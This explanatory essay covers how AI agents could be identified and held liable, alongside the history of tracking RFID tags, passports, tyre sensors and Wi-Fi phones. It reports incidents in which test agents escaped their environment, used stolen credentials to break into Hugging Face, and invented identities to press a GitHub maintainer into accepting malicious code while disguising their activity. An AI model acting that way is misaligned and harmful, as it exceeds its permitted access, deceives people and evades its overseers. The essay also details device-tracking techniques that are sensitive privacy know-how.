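As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each A-corp has a unique number, and an action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate. One or a few agents hold a master key and can issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents.

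The law would recognise the A-corp but not the agents inside it, so it couldn't escape liability by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its assets with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing.

Requiring every A-corp to have a known owner settles thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. The agent with the master key should therefore share broad powers only with agents that have the same goal. A-corps that choose badly will waste their assets and fail, and the survivors should each behave like a single agent. This prediction is based on how ordinary firms compete. Self-interest offers the least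 protection against an agent that needs the A-corp's money only once, for something drastic.

The home internet story is a fair test, and Arbel and colleagues work through part of it. They give the assistant the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". The assistant lets copy 1 inspect the network settings but not change them. Copy 5 may research outside services but not pay for them, and copy 12 may approve purchases of up to $100. The open-source agents may look at nearby routers and take notes. A seller who deals with copy 12 checks that its token covers the purchase and doesn't need to know whether copies 1 and 12 are the same agent. If the purchase goes wrong, investigators can trace the token to the A-corp and its owner. The assistant can also cancel copy 12's token without affecting the other sixteen.

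The scheme helps less with the break-in, because the contractor's router accepted a default password and would not have required a token. Permission to "take notes" restrains an agent only if the machine it connects to checks permissions. If build 3847.20b had signed a purchase along the way, the signature would give investigators a lead. Otherwise, they would have only the network records, which evidently led the FBI to the house without any agent identifier but don't show whether the householder's assistant or MeshBoost was to blame.

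The proposal also has a drawback for Ana, because her A-corp would show its number in every interaction, which would link her errands just as k4t9 does. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank reveals the holder only under legal process. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners when they form and to record changes of ownership publicly. If the letting site can look up the owner of A-corp 47291 in a public register, the comparison fails. Neither tracing nor contracts require an A-corp to show everyone the same number, so the registry could issue pairwise pseudonyms instead.

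### How Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered they had the same case

In July 2026 a swarm of agents with no known owner broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, describes many thousands of actions from a succession of short-lived computing environments. With more than 17,000 recorded events to study, the company could tell that the attacking software resembled a tool for security research, but not which language model was behind it or whether that model ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own. The disclosure names no operator, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

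While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face therefore learned in detail what the attacker did, but this alone did not identify the attacker.

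The attackers used identifiers that belonged to other people. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another company, which the report calls Organization 1. They reached Hugging Face through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open. An investigator who relied on any of these accounts to identify the attacker would have started with an innocent person.

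OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, in records of its own tests, but did not connect those records with the break-in. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents had escaped from the test environment and searched for the answers. There were many agents, running on two models in separate tests, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to them as "the agent". On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of the tests, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

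OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. These matches connected the two cases on 20 July, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

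In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the case to show that the victim sees the harm and the model provider sees the account behind the agent, but neither sees both. They accept that investigators can solve single cases by combining records from several companies, but they doubt that this can keep up with large numbers of agents. They propose a way to search providers' logs instead. The Hugging Face case was simpler than most because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider. If one of its customers had run the agents, OpenAI would also have had to trace the account to that customer.

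The case also shows that blocking an agent is different from shutting it down. Hugging Face blocked the intruders without knowing whose they were, but OpenAI's tests continued, and on 19 July agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Only OpenAI could end the tests, and it did so after its own alert. If the agents had carried an identifier that led to OpenAI, the tests could have ended several days earlier. But agents that escape through a route their operator doesn't know about are unlikely to sign their requests.

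A name doesn't establish who is liable, either. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under US computer-fraud law. He compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction.

### Operators who never register

An operator who plans to commit fraud has no reason to register an agent. The usual proposal is to make those who deal with agents ask for a credential, so that an unregistered agent can't open an account, sign a contract or move money. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

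They don't expect the market to achieve this alone. A seller of illegal goods prefers not to know who is buying, and an honest business may skip a check that takes time and loses customers. More seriously, many victims never choose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials, and neither did the defence contractor in the story.

Despite this objection, contracts, bans, reputation and limits on numbers can still work at any service that requires a credential, because the service can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent without finding its operator. Tracing still works only in part. A fraudster who avoids registration may need an account with a model provider, since the most capable models mostly run on providers' servers. Chocron and colleagues point to a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude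 Code to attack roughly thirty targets. But a criminal who runs an open model on private machines doesn't need such an account.

### Stolen keys, rented keys and straw owners

As the Hugging Face intrusion showed, agents can find and use other people's credentials without being told to. When a key is stolen, its owner may be investigated and banned for what the thief did. Owners with good reputations are at greater risk, because the keys that services trust are the most worth stealing. The A-corp rule could increase the harm from theft. If the law treats everything done under an A-corp's certificate as the A-corp's own act, a thief with Ana's master key might commit her A-corp to a lease.

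The best defense is to limit what a thief can do with each stolen credential. A thief who copies the token of copy 12 can approve purchases of up to $100 but cannot change the network settings, and the token may expire within the hour. Arbel and colleagues compare this to an employee's stolen laptop, where the company cancels one person's access and everyone else keeps working. An operator can therefore still stop an agent once somebody notices the theft, and a stolen token can misrepresent the thief's authority only within the token's limits. Tracing leads to someone who may know when and how the key went missing.

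Renting a key is harder to detect than stealing one because the owner cooperates. The signature is valid, and nobody reports a theft or cancels the key. A banned operator can return under a rented identity, and someone limited to one agent can run more by paying for each extra identity. The price may still discourage someone who wants ten thousand agents to send spam, but it would hardly deter someone who needs one agent for a large fraud. Tracing works better than after a theft because it leads to a person who knowingly lent the key and can probably say who paid for it.

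A straw owner signs as the legal owner of an agent that somebody else controls. Arbel and colleagues would make every A-corp disclose its owner, but the disclosed name doesn't prove who controls the agent. Ordinary company law requires even less disclosure. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form companies without naming the owners, and that federal ownership reporting now exempts companies formed in the United States. Limited liability adds to the problem, because if the A-corp has no assets, an injured person can collect nothing from it or its straw owner.

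Courts can look past the straw owner if the A-corp was a front for fraud or had too little money for its activities, but the injured person has to sue first. Sellers can protect themselves earlier by refusing to deal with an A-corp that has no funds. A compulsory deposit would also help, because it could pay for some of the harm whoever the real owner was. Tokens and cancellation work the same way with a straw owner, so it is still possible to make contracts with an A-corp and to stop it. But an offender can get around a ban by finding another person willing to sign.

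### Accounts that an agent opens for itself

Stolen, rented and borrowed identities all belong to real people, but agents can also invent identities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this during a security exercise in July 2026. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

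In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

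Bans, limits on numbers and local reputations need an identifier that stays the same at one service, and each account provided one. But all three fail if an agent can open new accounts at will. The invented identities could support one another, so a reputation based on other accounts' opinions was easy to fake. Later agents also took over old accounts, so an unchanged account name didn't show that the same agent had returned.

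An issuer can make new identities scarce by charging for them, tying them to hardware as Drake proposes, or checking that a distinct person stands behind each one. Simpler barriers may not be enough. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet, and got past four CAPTCHAs. Scarce identities would make bans and limits work again, but only at services that refused everyone without one, including people who now contribute to software projects under a pseudonym.

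No one identified the operator through the fake accounts. AISI learned of its agents' activity from its own security monitoring, which detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and later told GitHub what its agents had done. The attack had failed because a human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, without needing to know who had sent it. AISI warns that in several cases only such human vigilance prevented harm, and only narrowly.

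## Fixed serial numbers in RFID tags

Permanent identifiers like Hood's and Drake's would give every service the same value to record. Retailers and engineers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s with RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags. An RFID tag is a microchip with an antenna, often inside a sticker, that transmits a number when a reading device queries it by radio. Building passes and the chips in pets work this way. *RFID Security and Privacy* (Juels, 2005) surveys the problems these tags cause. Most cheap tags are passive, which means they have no battery and draw power from the reader's signal. They reply to any compatible reader in range, without the person carrying the tag noticing. The range may be half a metre or tens of metres, depending on the type of tag. A barcode usually shows only what kind of product an item is, whereas a tag's number distinguishes one chocolate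 bar from millions of identical bars.

Suppose Ana's winter coat contains a tag with the number 58213. Like k4t9, the number includes no information about her. On Monday a reader at the entrance to her clinic records 58213, and on Wednesday a reader in a letting agent's doorway records it again. The two records share a number but don't include her name. On Friday Ana wears the coat to a pharmacy and pays by card, and a reader at the till stores 58213 next to her name. Anyone who obtains all three records can attach her name to the two earlier visits and to any later ones. A reader beside the staff entrance at work, where she shows her badge, could also have linked the number to her name.

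Removing the serial number and keeping only the product type gives limited protection, since people carry several tagged items at once. The combination of a certain coat, pair of boots and bag may identify their owner, much as Ana's city, occupation and illness nearly identified her. The fixed number is also weak evidence in an investigation. Juels notes that copying a basic tag takes little money or skill, so a reading of 58213 doesn't prove that Ana's coat was there.

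### What happened when shops planned to tag everything

Retailers wanted a tag on every item so they could monitor their shelves and let customers check out by pushing a trolley past a reader. Gillette ordered half a billion tags, as Juels, Rivest and Szydlo reported in *The Blocker Tag* (2003). That year, the clothing company Benetton faced a boycott and dropped its plans to tag garments, although Juels says there were misconceptions about its intentions. Marks and Spencer put its tags in price labels, which customers could remove and throw away.

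Regulators did little in these years. California's state assembly considered RFID privacy bills in 2004 and 2005 but rejected them. The US Federal Trade Commission published a report but announced no plans for rules. EPCglobal, the industry body in charge of the main tag standard, issued guidelines telling its members to inform customers about tags and give them a way to disable or remove the tags, but the guidelines barely covered tags that stayed active after a sale. Juels thought good rules would be hard to write, because a shop cannot control who reads a tag once the customer has left. Meanwhile, the internet company Verisign was offering a service that combined different organisations' sightings of the same tag, so the clinic and the letting agent would not have had to contact each other.

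### Killing, blocking and locking

EPCglobal's standard included a "kill" command that permanently disables a tag. The reader must send a 32-bit PIN with the command, so that vandals can't kill tags at will. A shop could kill the tag in Ana's coat at the till, and nobody could use it to follow her afterwards. But she then couldn't use the tag to return the coat without a receipt, and a library can't kill the tags in books it expects back. The trade magazine eWeek also reported a complaint that shoppers couldn't verify that a shop had killed a tag.

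Juels, Rivest and Szydlo wanted tags to work at home but not in the street. Their blocker tag exploits the method that many readers use to separate several tags' signals. The reader requests the first bit of the number from every tag in range. If some send 0 and others send 1, the signals collide, and the reader queries the two groups separately, one bit at a time, until it has isolated each number. With tags 001, 011 and 110 in range, the signals collide at the first bit, then at the second bit of the two numbers that begin with 0.

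A blocker tag answers every query with both 0 and 1, which forces the reader to explore every possible number, or about 8 × 10²⁸ of them for 96-bit numbers. The blocker interferes only with numbers that begin with 1, so the shop can still read its own stock, whose numbers begin with 0. The till changes the first bit of each item's number to 1 at the sale. A blocker in the carrier bag would hide Ana's shopping on the way home, and her refrigerator could read the tags once she had unpacked. Juels warns that a blocker can fail even when it is well placed, and that better readers might be able to filter out its signal.

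Weis and colleagues proposed the hash lock, in which the tag itself controls access to its serial number. The owner chooses a secret *x* and stores its hash, *y*, on the tag. The tag replies to every query with *y* and reveals its serial number only to a reader that sends *x*. The tag can check *x* by hashing it and comparing the result with *y*, but a stranger can't work out *x* from *y*. However, *y* never changes, so the three readers could still track the coat by recording *y* instead of 58213.

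The randomised hash lock removes this constant value. At each query the tag generates a new random number *r* and sends

*r*, H(*r*, ID)

where H is the hash function and ID is the tag's own number. The readings at the clinic and the letting agent's no longer match. This works only if strangers can't guess the ID, so the version in Juels's survey gives each tag a secret key for the purpose.

### The cost of recognising a disguised tag

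The shop that sold the coat receives the same scrambled reply as everyone else, but it has a list of every ID it has issued. To recognise the coat, it hashes the first ID on the list together with *r*, compares the result with the tag's reply, and continues down the list until one matches. It can't calculate the hashes in advance because *r* is new each time, and it can't narrow the search because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. With *n* tags, the search takes *n*/2 attempts on average and *n* at worst. Avoine, Dysli and Oechslin, in *Reducing Time Complexity in RFID Systems*, write this as O(*n*), meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of tags.

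Suppose a computer calculates 10 million hashes a second. A library with a million books could identify one in a twentieth of a second, which is fast enough at a lending desk. A retailer with a billion tagged items would need 50 seconds for each item, or more than half an hour for a trolley of forty. If the tags sent fixed numbers, the retailer could look each one up in an index almost instantly, but any stranger who had recorded a tag's number could also recognise that tag later.

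Researchers have found ways to shorten the search, but Juels says every proposal adds a new requirement or gives up some security or privacy. Molnar and Wagner arrange the keys in a tree. A tree with three levels and 1,000 branches at each can cover a billion tags. Each tag needs only three keys, and the reader finds the right branch one level at a time. But neighbouring tags share keys, so an attacker who extracts the keys from one tag can use the shared ones to help recognise others. In other designs the tag scrambles a counter instead of a random number, so the reader can calculate each tag's next few replies in advance.

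| How the tag replies | Work for the rightful reader, with a billion tags | What a stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The same value every time, hashed or not | One lookup | Follow the tag everywhere |
| Randomised hash lock | Up to a billion hashes | Very little without the secret ID |
| Tree of keys | Up to 3,000 hashes | Extract one tag's keys and partly recognise others |
| Counter, with expected replies stored in advance | One lookup in a table with several entries per tag | Query the tag until its replies run past the end of the table |
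| A value that changes only after a rightful reader has checked the tag | One lookup | Follow the tag between checks |

Tile's Bluetooth trackers, which help people find lost belongings, cycle through a limited set of identifiers. According to *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025), each tracker has 8,640 identifiers and repeats the cycle every 90 days, which works out to a new identifier every 15 minutes. A list that short is easy to calculate in advance, but a stranger who recorded one identifier in March could use it to recognise the tracker in June.

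Public-key encryption can avoid the search. Juels and Pappu proposed a scheme for banknotes in which the tag transmits the note's serial number in encrypted form, and only a law-enforcement agency has the key to decrypt it. Shops and banks would periodically re-encrypt the number, which changes its appearance without revealing it. The agency could decrypt any reading directly, however many notes there were, but strangers couldn't match readings from before and after a re-encryption. The tags lacked the computing power to encrypt the number themselves, so the scheme needed special equipment in shops. The computers that run AI agents could easily encrypt an identifier afresh for every request. For agents, therefore, the main difficulty is that users must trust whoever holds the decryption key.

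### Tyre sensors that still broadcast fixed numbers

Many cars have a battery-powered sensor in each wheel that sends the car's computer the tyre pressure and an unencrypted number that stays the same for years. *Can’t Hide Your Stride* (Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use these numbers to follow cars. According to The Autopian's *The Signals From Your Car’s Tire Pressure Sensors*, the researchers placed five receivers, costing about $100 each, in buildings 10 to 50 metres from roads and parking areas. In ten weeks the receivers picked up more than six million messages from over 20,000 vehicles. The researchers also developed ways to work out which four sensors belonged to the same car, which made recognition more reliable.

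The researchers studied the movements of 12 volunteers' cars in more detail. One arrived at work at eight, left at five and never appeared on Fridays, so they concluded that its driver had a full-time job and usually worked from home on Fridays. Another passed the workplace in the evening, apparently because the driver was taking a university course nearby. These inferences come from only a few volunteers' cars, so they don't show that such a network could reconstruct the routines of all 20,000 vehicles it can detect.

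The Autopian, a motoring website, doubts that criminals would track cars through their tyre sensors, since a burglar has easier ways to find out when a house is empty. It adds that governments already use roadside cameras and that the sensors don't transmit the driver's name. But as with Ana's coat, someone tracking a car needs to learn the name only once, perhaps from a parking permit. IMDEA Networks' *Your car’s tire sensors could be used to track you* (2026), a statement from the Madrid institute where some of the researchers worked, argues that radio tracking is harder to notice than cameras because the signals pass through walls and the receivers can be hidden. The United Nations cybersecurity rules for vehicles, which some 54 countries apply, don't cover tyre sensors.

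*Can Tire Pressure Sensors Enable Vehicle Tracking?* (2026), from the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, which took part in the study, recommends encryption or privacy-preserving identifiers. As with RFID tags, the encrypted value would have to change with each message. With a randomised hash lock, a car's computer would calculate at most four hashes per message, because it needs to recognise only the car's own four sensors. The manufacturer would still have to pay for sensors that can calculate a hash, and garages would need a way to register replacements. Similarly, a clinic that only had to recognise the agents of its own 5,000 patients would have a much shorter list to search than an issuer tracing one agent among 80 million.

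### Passports that people could recognise despite random numbers

A device that changes its number can still be tracked if it behaves recognisably in other ways. The RFID chips in most electronic passports choose a new random number for each session with a reader. But in *A Traceability Attack Against e-Passports* (2010), Chothia and Smirnov found a way to recognise an individual passport without reading the data on it.

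The attacker first records a genuine session, for instance at border control, in which the official reader sends the passport an encrypted message. The message contains a random number that the passport has just issued and carries a checksum calculated with a key unique to that passport. Later, the attacker replays the message to an unknown passport. If it is a different passport, the checksum is wrong and the chip rejects the message immediately. If it is the same passport, the checksum is correct, so the chip decrypts the message and only then rejects it because the random number is out of date.

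Chothia and Smirnov tested ten passports from six countries with a reader that cost about $50. French passports gave one error code for a message that failed the first check and another for a message that passed it but was still rejected. The other passports gave the same code for both but took longer to reject a message that had passed the first check. The delay was about 2.8 milliseconds for British passports, 4 to 5 for German, Greek and Irish ones, and 7 for a Russian one. For the four nationalities whose error rates they calculated, a single comparison would give the wrong answer at most 8.4 per cent of the time, and taking the best of three reduced this to 2 per cent. Their program then identified the passport correctly in all 20 trials.

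Moving passports were harder to recognise. A single comparison was wrong up to 32 per cent of the time, and 100 readings, taking just under a minute, still left an error rate of about 10 per cent. The attacker must also get close, because a reader within legal power limits works at about 9 centimetres and a more powerful one at perhaps 50. RFID Journal's *Tracking People With RFID Passports* (2010) responded to the research with "So what?" The errors and short range make the attack a poor way to monitor a crowd, but it could still show when a particular person passed through a doorway.

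Chothia and Smirnov proposed standardising the error codes and making the chip decrypt every message, even after a failed checksum, so that both rejections take the same time. Their proposal came too late for the tens of millions of passports already in use. It may also be incomplete. In *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity*, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues later found a way to link sessions that stems from the international passport standard itself, not from how individual countries implemented it. According to the Luxembourg science website science.lu, a device within several metres could use that flaw to track a passport it could not read.

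The radio signal can also identify a chip. Juels had warned that small manufacturing differences might give each tag a "radio fingerprint", which would defeat even the best privacy protocol. Chothia and Smirnov report that Danev and colleagues identified passports this way in 2009, with an error rate of 2 to 4 per cent. But they had to put each passport in a custom-built wooden frame to measure its signal, and they considered the method better suited to detecting counterfeits than to following people.

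## Changing Wi-Fi addresses, and how phones were still recognised

Phones used to broadcast a fixed number, much as RFID tags did. Since 2014 manufacturers have gradually replaced it with random numbers, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether a stranger can still recognise a phone.

A Wi-Fi device attaches a number called a MAC (media access control) address to the messages it sends. The address has 48 bits. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, sells each manufacturer a 24-bit prefix, and the manufacturer gives every device a different value for the other 24 bits. The address therefore shows who made a device and distinguishes it from every other device in the world. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the address. *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Henry and Lee, 2025) explains that other devices must read it to tell whether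 a message is for them and which key will decrypt it.

A phone also sends an address when it isn't connected to a network. To find one, it broadcasts short messages called probe requests, and Wi-Fi access points in range reply. Anyone nearby with a cheap receiver can record the probes. A shop could use them to count returning customers, and a company with receivers in many shops could follow a phone from one to the next.

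Governments and companies took advantage of this. *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices* (Martin, Mayberry and colleagues, 2017) reports that intelligence agencies in countries such as Russia and China, as well as private companies, were trying to track phones. *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025) cites a 2013 newspaper report that rubbish bins in London were tracking smartphones. Probes could also reveal where a phone had been, because some phones broadcast the names of networks they had used. *Exploration of User Privacy in 802.11 Probe Requests with MAC Address Randomization* (Bravenec, Torres-Sospedra and colleagues, 2022) notes that anyone can look up such names in public databases of access points.

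### Which address a phone shows, and when

Random addresses rely on a bit in the first byte that marks them as locally assigned, meaning the manufacturer didn't issue them. Another bit shows whether an address refers to one device or a group. A phone that sets these two bits correctly and picks the other 46 at random has about 70 trillion addresses to choose from. Apple used this method when it introduced randomisation in September 2014. Many Android phones instead kept a 24-bit prefix that belongs to Google and changed only the remaining 24 bits, which still allows almost 17 million addresses. *Three Years Later* (Fenske, Brown and colleagues, 2021) considers these methods about equally private if a phone uses them consistently. However, an unusual method can reveal what kind of phone it is.

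At first, phones used random addresses only to look for networks and returned to the true address when they joined one. Martin and colleagues considered this less of a problem, because people usually stay in one place while connected and some networks need a stable address. But the networks at someone's home and office still received the same address. Windows 10 offered random addresses for connected devices in 2015. Android 10 turned them on by default for new networks in 2019, and iOS 14 did the same in 2020.

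These systems normally choose one random address for each network name and reuse it whenever the device returns. The address works as a pairwise pseudonym, so Ana's clinic and a café can't match their records of her phone by address. A test version of Apple's iOS 14 replaced the address after 48 hours, but Fenske and colleagues found that the finished version kept it until the user told the phone to forget the network. Zúñiga and colleagues tested several operating systems in 2021, and by March 2025 they had seen no significant difference in how often the addresses changed.

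Anyone can copy a network's name, which weakens this protection. For example, many universities call their network "eduroam". An attacker can set up an access point with the same name, and a phone that has used the real network may join and show the address it used there. The attacker can then recognise the phone again, though without learning its true address. To avoid the same weakness, an agent's pairwise pseudonym should depend on something the service can prove, such as control of its web domain.

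### How researchers defeated the early versions

Martin and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi traffic in public places from January 2015 to December 2016. They collected about 66 million probe requests containing 2.6 million different addresses, about 53 per cent of them random. Far fewer than half of the devices used randomisation, but a single phone that did could produce tens of thousands of addresses, while a phone that didn't produced only one. Apple devices accounted for about 95 per cent of the random addresses. The researchers never saw a Samsung phone use a random address, although Samsung was the largest maker of Android phones.

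They reported that they could defeat randomisation on about 96 per cent of Android phones just by listening. Fenske and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, later explained that this figure includes the many phones that never randomised their addresses. It therefore shows how few Android phones hid their true address, but is much weaker evidence of how well randomisation worked on the phones that had it.

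The most serious weakness was that phones leaked their true address. Nearly every Android model that randomised its address also occasionally sent probes with the true one, for no obvious reason. In the laboratory, turning on the screen or receiving a call, even an unanswered one, also triggered such probes.

The researchers connected a phone's true address to its random ones by using the sequence number in each probe, which normally increased by one. If one address sent number 1,041 and a different address sent 1,042 a moment later, both messages probably came from the same phone. A listener could follow the numbers through several random addresses until the true one appeared. This worked only while the phone stayed within range, because a listener who missed much of the sequence couldn't tell where it resumed.

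Other parts of the probe stayed constant when the address changed. Some phones included an identifier for Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a simplified way to join a network. The phone calculated this identifier from its true address by a method anyone could repeat, so the researchers built a 2.5-terabyte table of the identifiers for likely addresses. They recovered a true address from 3,187 of 3,188 identifiers. But only 29 per cent of the random Android addresses came with a WPS identifier, and Apple phones didn't send one.

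Nearly all phones also listed technical capabilities, such as the data rates they supported. The list was less distinctive than a WPS identifier, but it helped the researchers filter out other phones' probes before following the sequence numbers. They first had to learn how each model behaved, because most Android phones sent one list with random addresses and another with the true address.

Timing can also link probes. In 2016 Matte and colleagues recognised devices by the intervals between their messages, with a success rate of about 77 per cent. They had simulated the random addresses in their test recordings, so the result doesn't show how well timing worked against phones that really changed their addresses.

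Martin and colleagues found another flaw in every device they tested, including Apple's, but an attacker had to transmit to exploit it. Wi-Fi devices avoid interfering with each other by exchanging short messages. One device sends a "request to send", and the device it addresses replies "clear to send". Phones using random addresses still replied to requests sent to their true address. Some Android phones did so even in airplane mode, because location services had switched the radio on.

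An attacker can use this flaw only on a phone whose true address they already know. Fenske and colleagues point out that there are too many possible addresses to try them all. Someone who had recorded the true address of Ana's phone on her home network could check whether the phone was near the clinic, but couldn't identify everyone in the waiting room.

### What manufacturers fixed

For the follow-up study, Fenske and colleagues tested 160 phone models made between 2012 and 2020. They put each phone in a box that blocked outside radio signals and recorded its probes, first with the phone untouched and then while a small robot tapped the screen. Many of the old weaknesses had disappeared from newer phones.

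| Weakness | Phones in the 2017 study | Newer phones in the 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| True address in probes | Nearly every Android model that randomised | One of 21 recent models, and only while in use |
| WPS identifier | Sent with 29 per cent of random Android addresses | Absent from Android 8 onwards |
| Predictable sequence numbers | Android and Apple phones | Most recent models jump to a new random number |
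| Distinctive list of capabilities | Nearly all phones | Nearly all phones |
| Reply to a request sent to the true address | Every device tested | Later Apple and Samsung models no longer reply; some LG and Motorola models from 2019 still do |

Buying a new phone often helped more than updating an old one. Of 51 devices that received a major software update, 13 began to randomise more consistently, and the rest mostly behaved as before. One model stopped randomising after the update. Random sequence numbers seemed to depend on the phone's hardware, so an update might not be able to add them.

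The capability lists didn't become noticeably more private. Google deliberately shortened its phones' lists to three items, but hardly any other manufacturer used the same three. Google phones were fairly rare, so the short list made them easier to recognise. A shorter list helps only if many other phones send the same one, so Fenske and colleagues recommend that manufacturers agree on a common list.

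Older devices also stay in use for years. Bravenec and colleagues recorded probes at a small university office for six days in December 2021. They identified 1,023 devices from the addresses and other details, and 212 of these still didn't randomise their addresses. The total is an estimate, because a device that changed its address could be counted more than once. But the 212 were easy to follow, and the recordings showed when each was in or near the office.

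A phone may give a network other identifying details after joining it. Some of the Android phones in the 2021 study sent their model name when they requested an internet address. The owner can usually change this name, but a personalised name such as "Ana's phone" would be easier to track than "Galaxy Note 9". Many workplace networks also require a username, which stays the same when the phone's address changes. Because one constant detail can link a phone's old and new addresses, Zúñiga and colleagues cite guidance that a device should simultaneously change its MAC address, its internet address and the identifier it uses to request an internet address.

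### Telling identical phones apart

A capability list describes a phone's Wi-Fi chip and software, so phones of the same model with the same software usually send the same list. Suppose 1,000 phones pass a shop in a day, and 50 of them share a model and software. Their list provides log₂(1,000/50), or about 4.3 bits, of identifying information and leaves 50 candidates. If only one phone of a rare model passes, its list provides about 10 bits and singles it out.

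In *MAC Address De-Randomization using Multi-Channel Sniffers and Two-Stage Clustering* (2024), Baccichet, Innamorati and colleagues tested this with groups of identical phones, including four iPhone 11s running the same version of iOS. Their clustering program grouped similar messages without knowing which phone sent them. When it compared only the capability lists and similar fields, it put identical phones in the same group and so counted too few devices.

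The researchers then compared how the phones searched for networks. Two Google Pixel 3a phones searched the Wi-Fi channels in different orders, perhaps because each tried the channels used by its owner's usual networks. Adding channel order helped the program separate identical phones. This method worked poorly for some iPhones, which sent only two to four different messages at a time, mostly on one channel. In the full collection of phones, the program counted about two devices too many because it treated changes in one phone's behaviour as separate phones. If the explanation about usual networks is right, the owner's past behaviour distinguished otherwise identical phones, and users' habits might similarly distinguish copies of one AI agent.

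*Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?* (Puig, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher success rate for clustering. The researchers used existing recordings of 22 phones, none newer than the iPhone 12. Their best program assigned 89.6 per cent of probes to the right phone. It compared each capability separately and used the signal strength at three receivers. However, the recordings contained no usable signal strengths, so the researchers simulated them as if each phone stood still within five metres of a central point.

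Without signal strength, the program averaged 88.28 per cent. This average covers several tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the result for all 22 phones, but it suggests most of the accuracy came from the contents of the probes. Adding the intervals between probes often helped a simpler program but made the best one less accurate, because it treated the variation in timing as noise.

The 89.6 per cent figure also overstates how many phones the program could recognise. Three phones sent about two-thirds of all the probes, and the program grouped all of those correctly. It got none right for five of the 22 phones, including both Pixel 3a phones. If each phone counts equally, the average success rate is 66.5 per cent. The recordings lasted only 20 minutes per phone, so the study doesn't show whether the program would recognise the same phone a day later.

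Signal strength could help distinguish two identical phones on opposite sides of a room, since each receiver would pick them up at different strengths. But signal strength depends on where a phone is, so a phone that leaves and comes back to a different seat will produce different readings.

Differences in radio hardware last longer. Wi-Fi chips have radio fingerprints, just as passport chips do. Mazokha, Bao and colleagues had placed 54 sensors along a street in West Palm Beach, Florida, to study how people moved, but devices' changing random addresses broke up the routes and made the street look busier than it was. In *MobRFFI* (2025), they therefore wanted to recognise devices by their radio fingerprints.

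They trained a neural network to recognise these fingerprints and tested whether it could tell known transmitters from new ones. With one receiver, it was right 81 per cent of the time when the recordings all came from a single day, but only 41 per cent when they came from two days almost three weeks apart. Combining several receivers raised both figures to 100 per cent. The devices were a few dozen test transmitters fixed to a laboratory ceiling, and the receivers were specialised research equipment. A phone carried through a crowd would probably be harder to recognise. But if the method worked on phones, changing the address or making every capability list identical would not stop it.

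### What networks lost, and how the IEEE responded

Many networks relied on each device keeping the same MAC address. Henry and Lee describe networks that admit or block devices by MAC address, and others that use it to give a returning device its previous internet address. Support staff use the MAC address to follow one device's messages when they look for a fault. A police force may legally require an internet provider to identify a suspect's communications, and the provider may use the MAC address to find the right device. When the address changes, these systems may not recognise a phone that has connected before.

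Frequent changes cause further problems. A phone that changes its address while connected has to disconnect and rejoin, which can interrupt a call or download. Henry and Lee warn that if many devices changed their addresses every hour or more often, some network equipment might not keep up. Duplicate addresses are much less of a problem. Trials at engineering meetings in 2014 and 2015, described by Zúñiga and colleagues, found a negligible chance of two devices picking the same random address.

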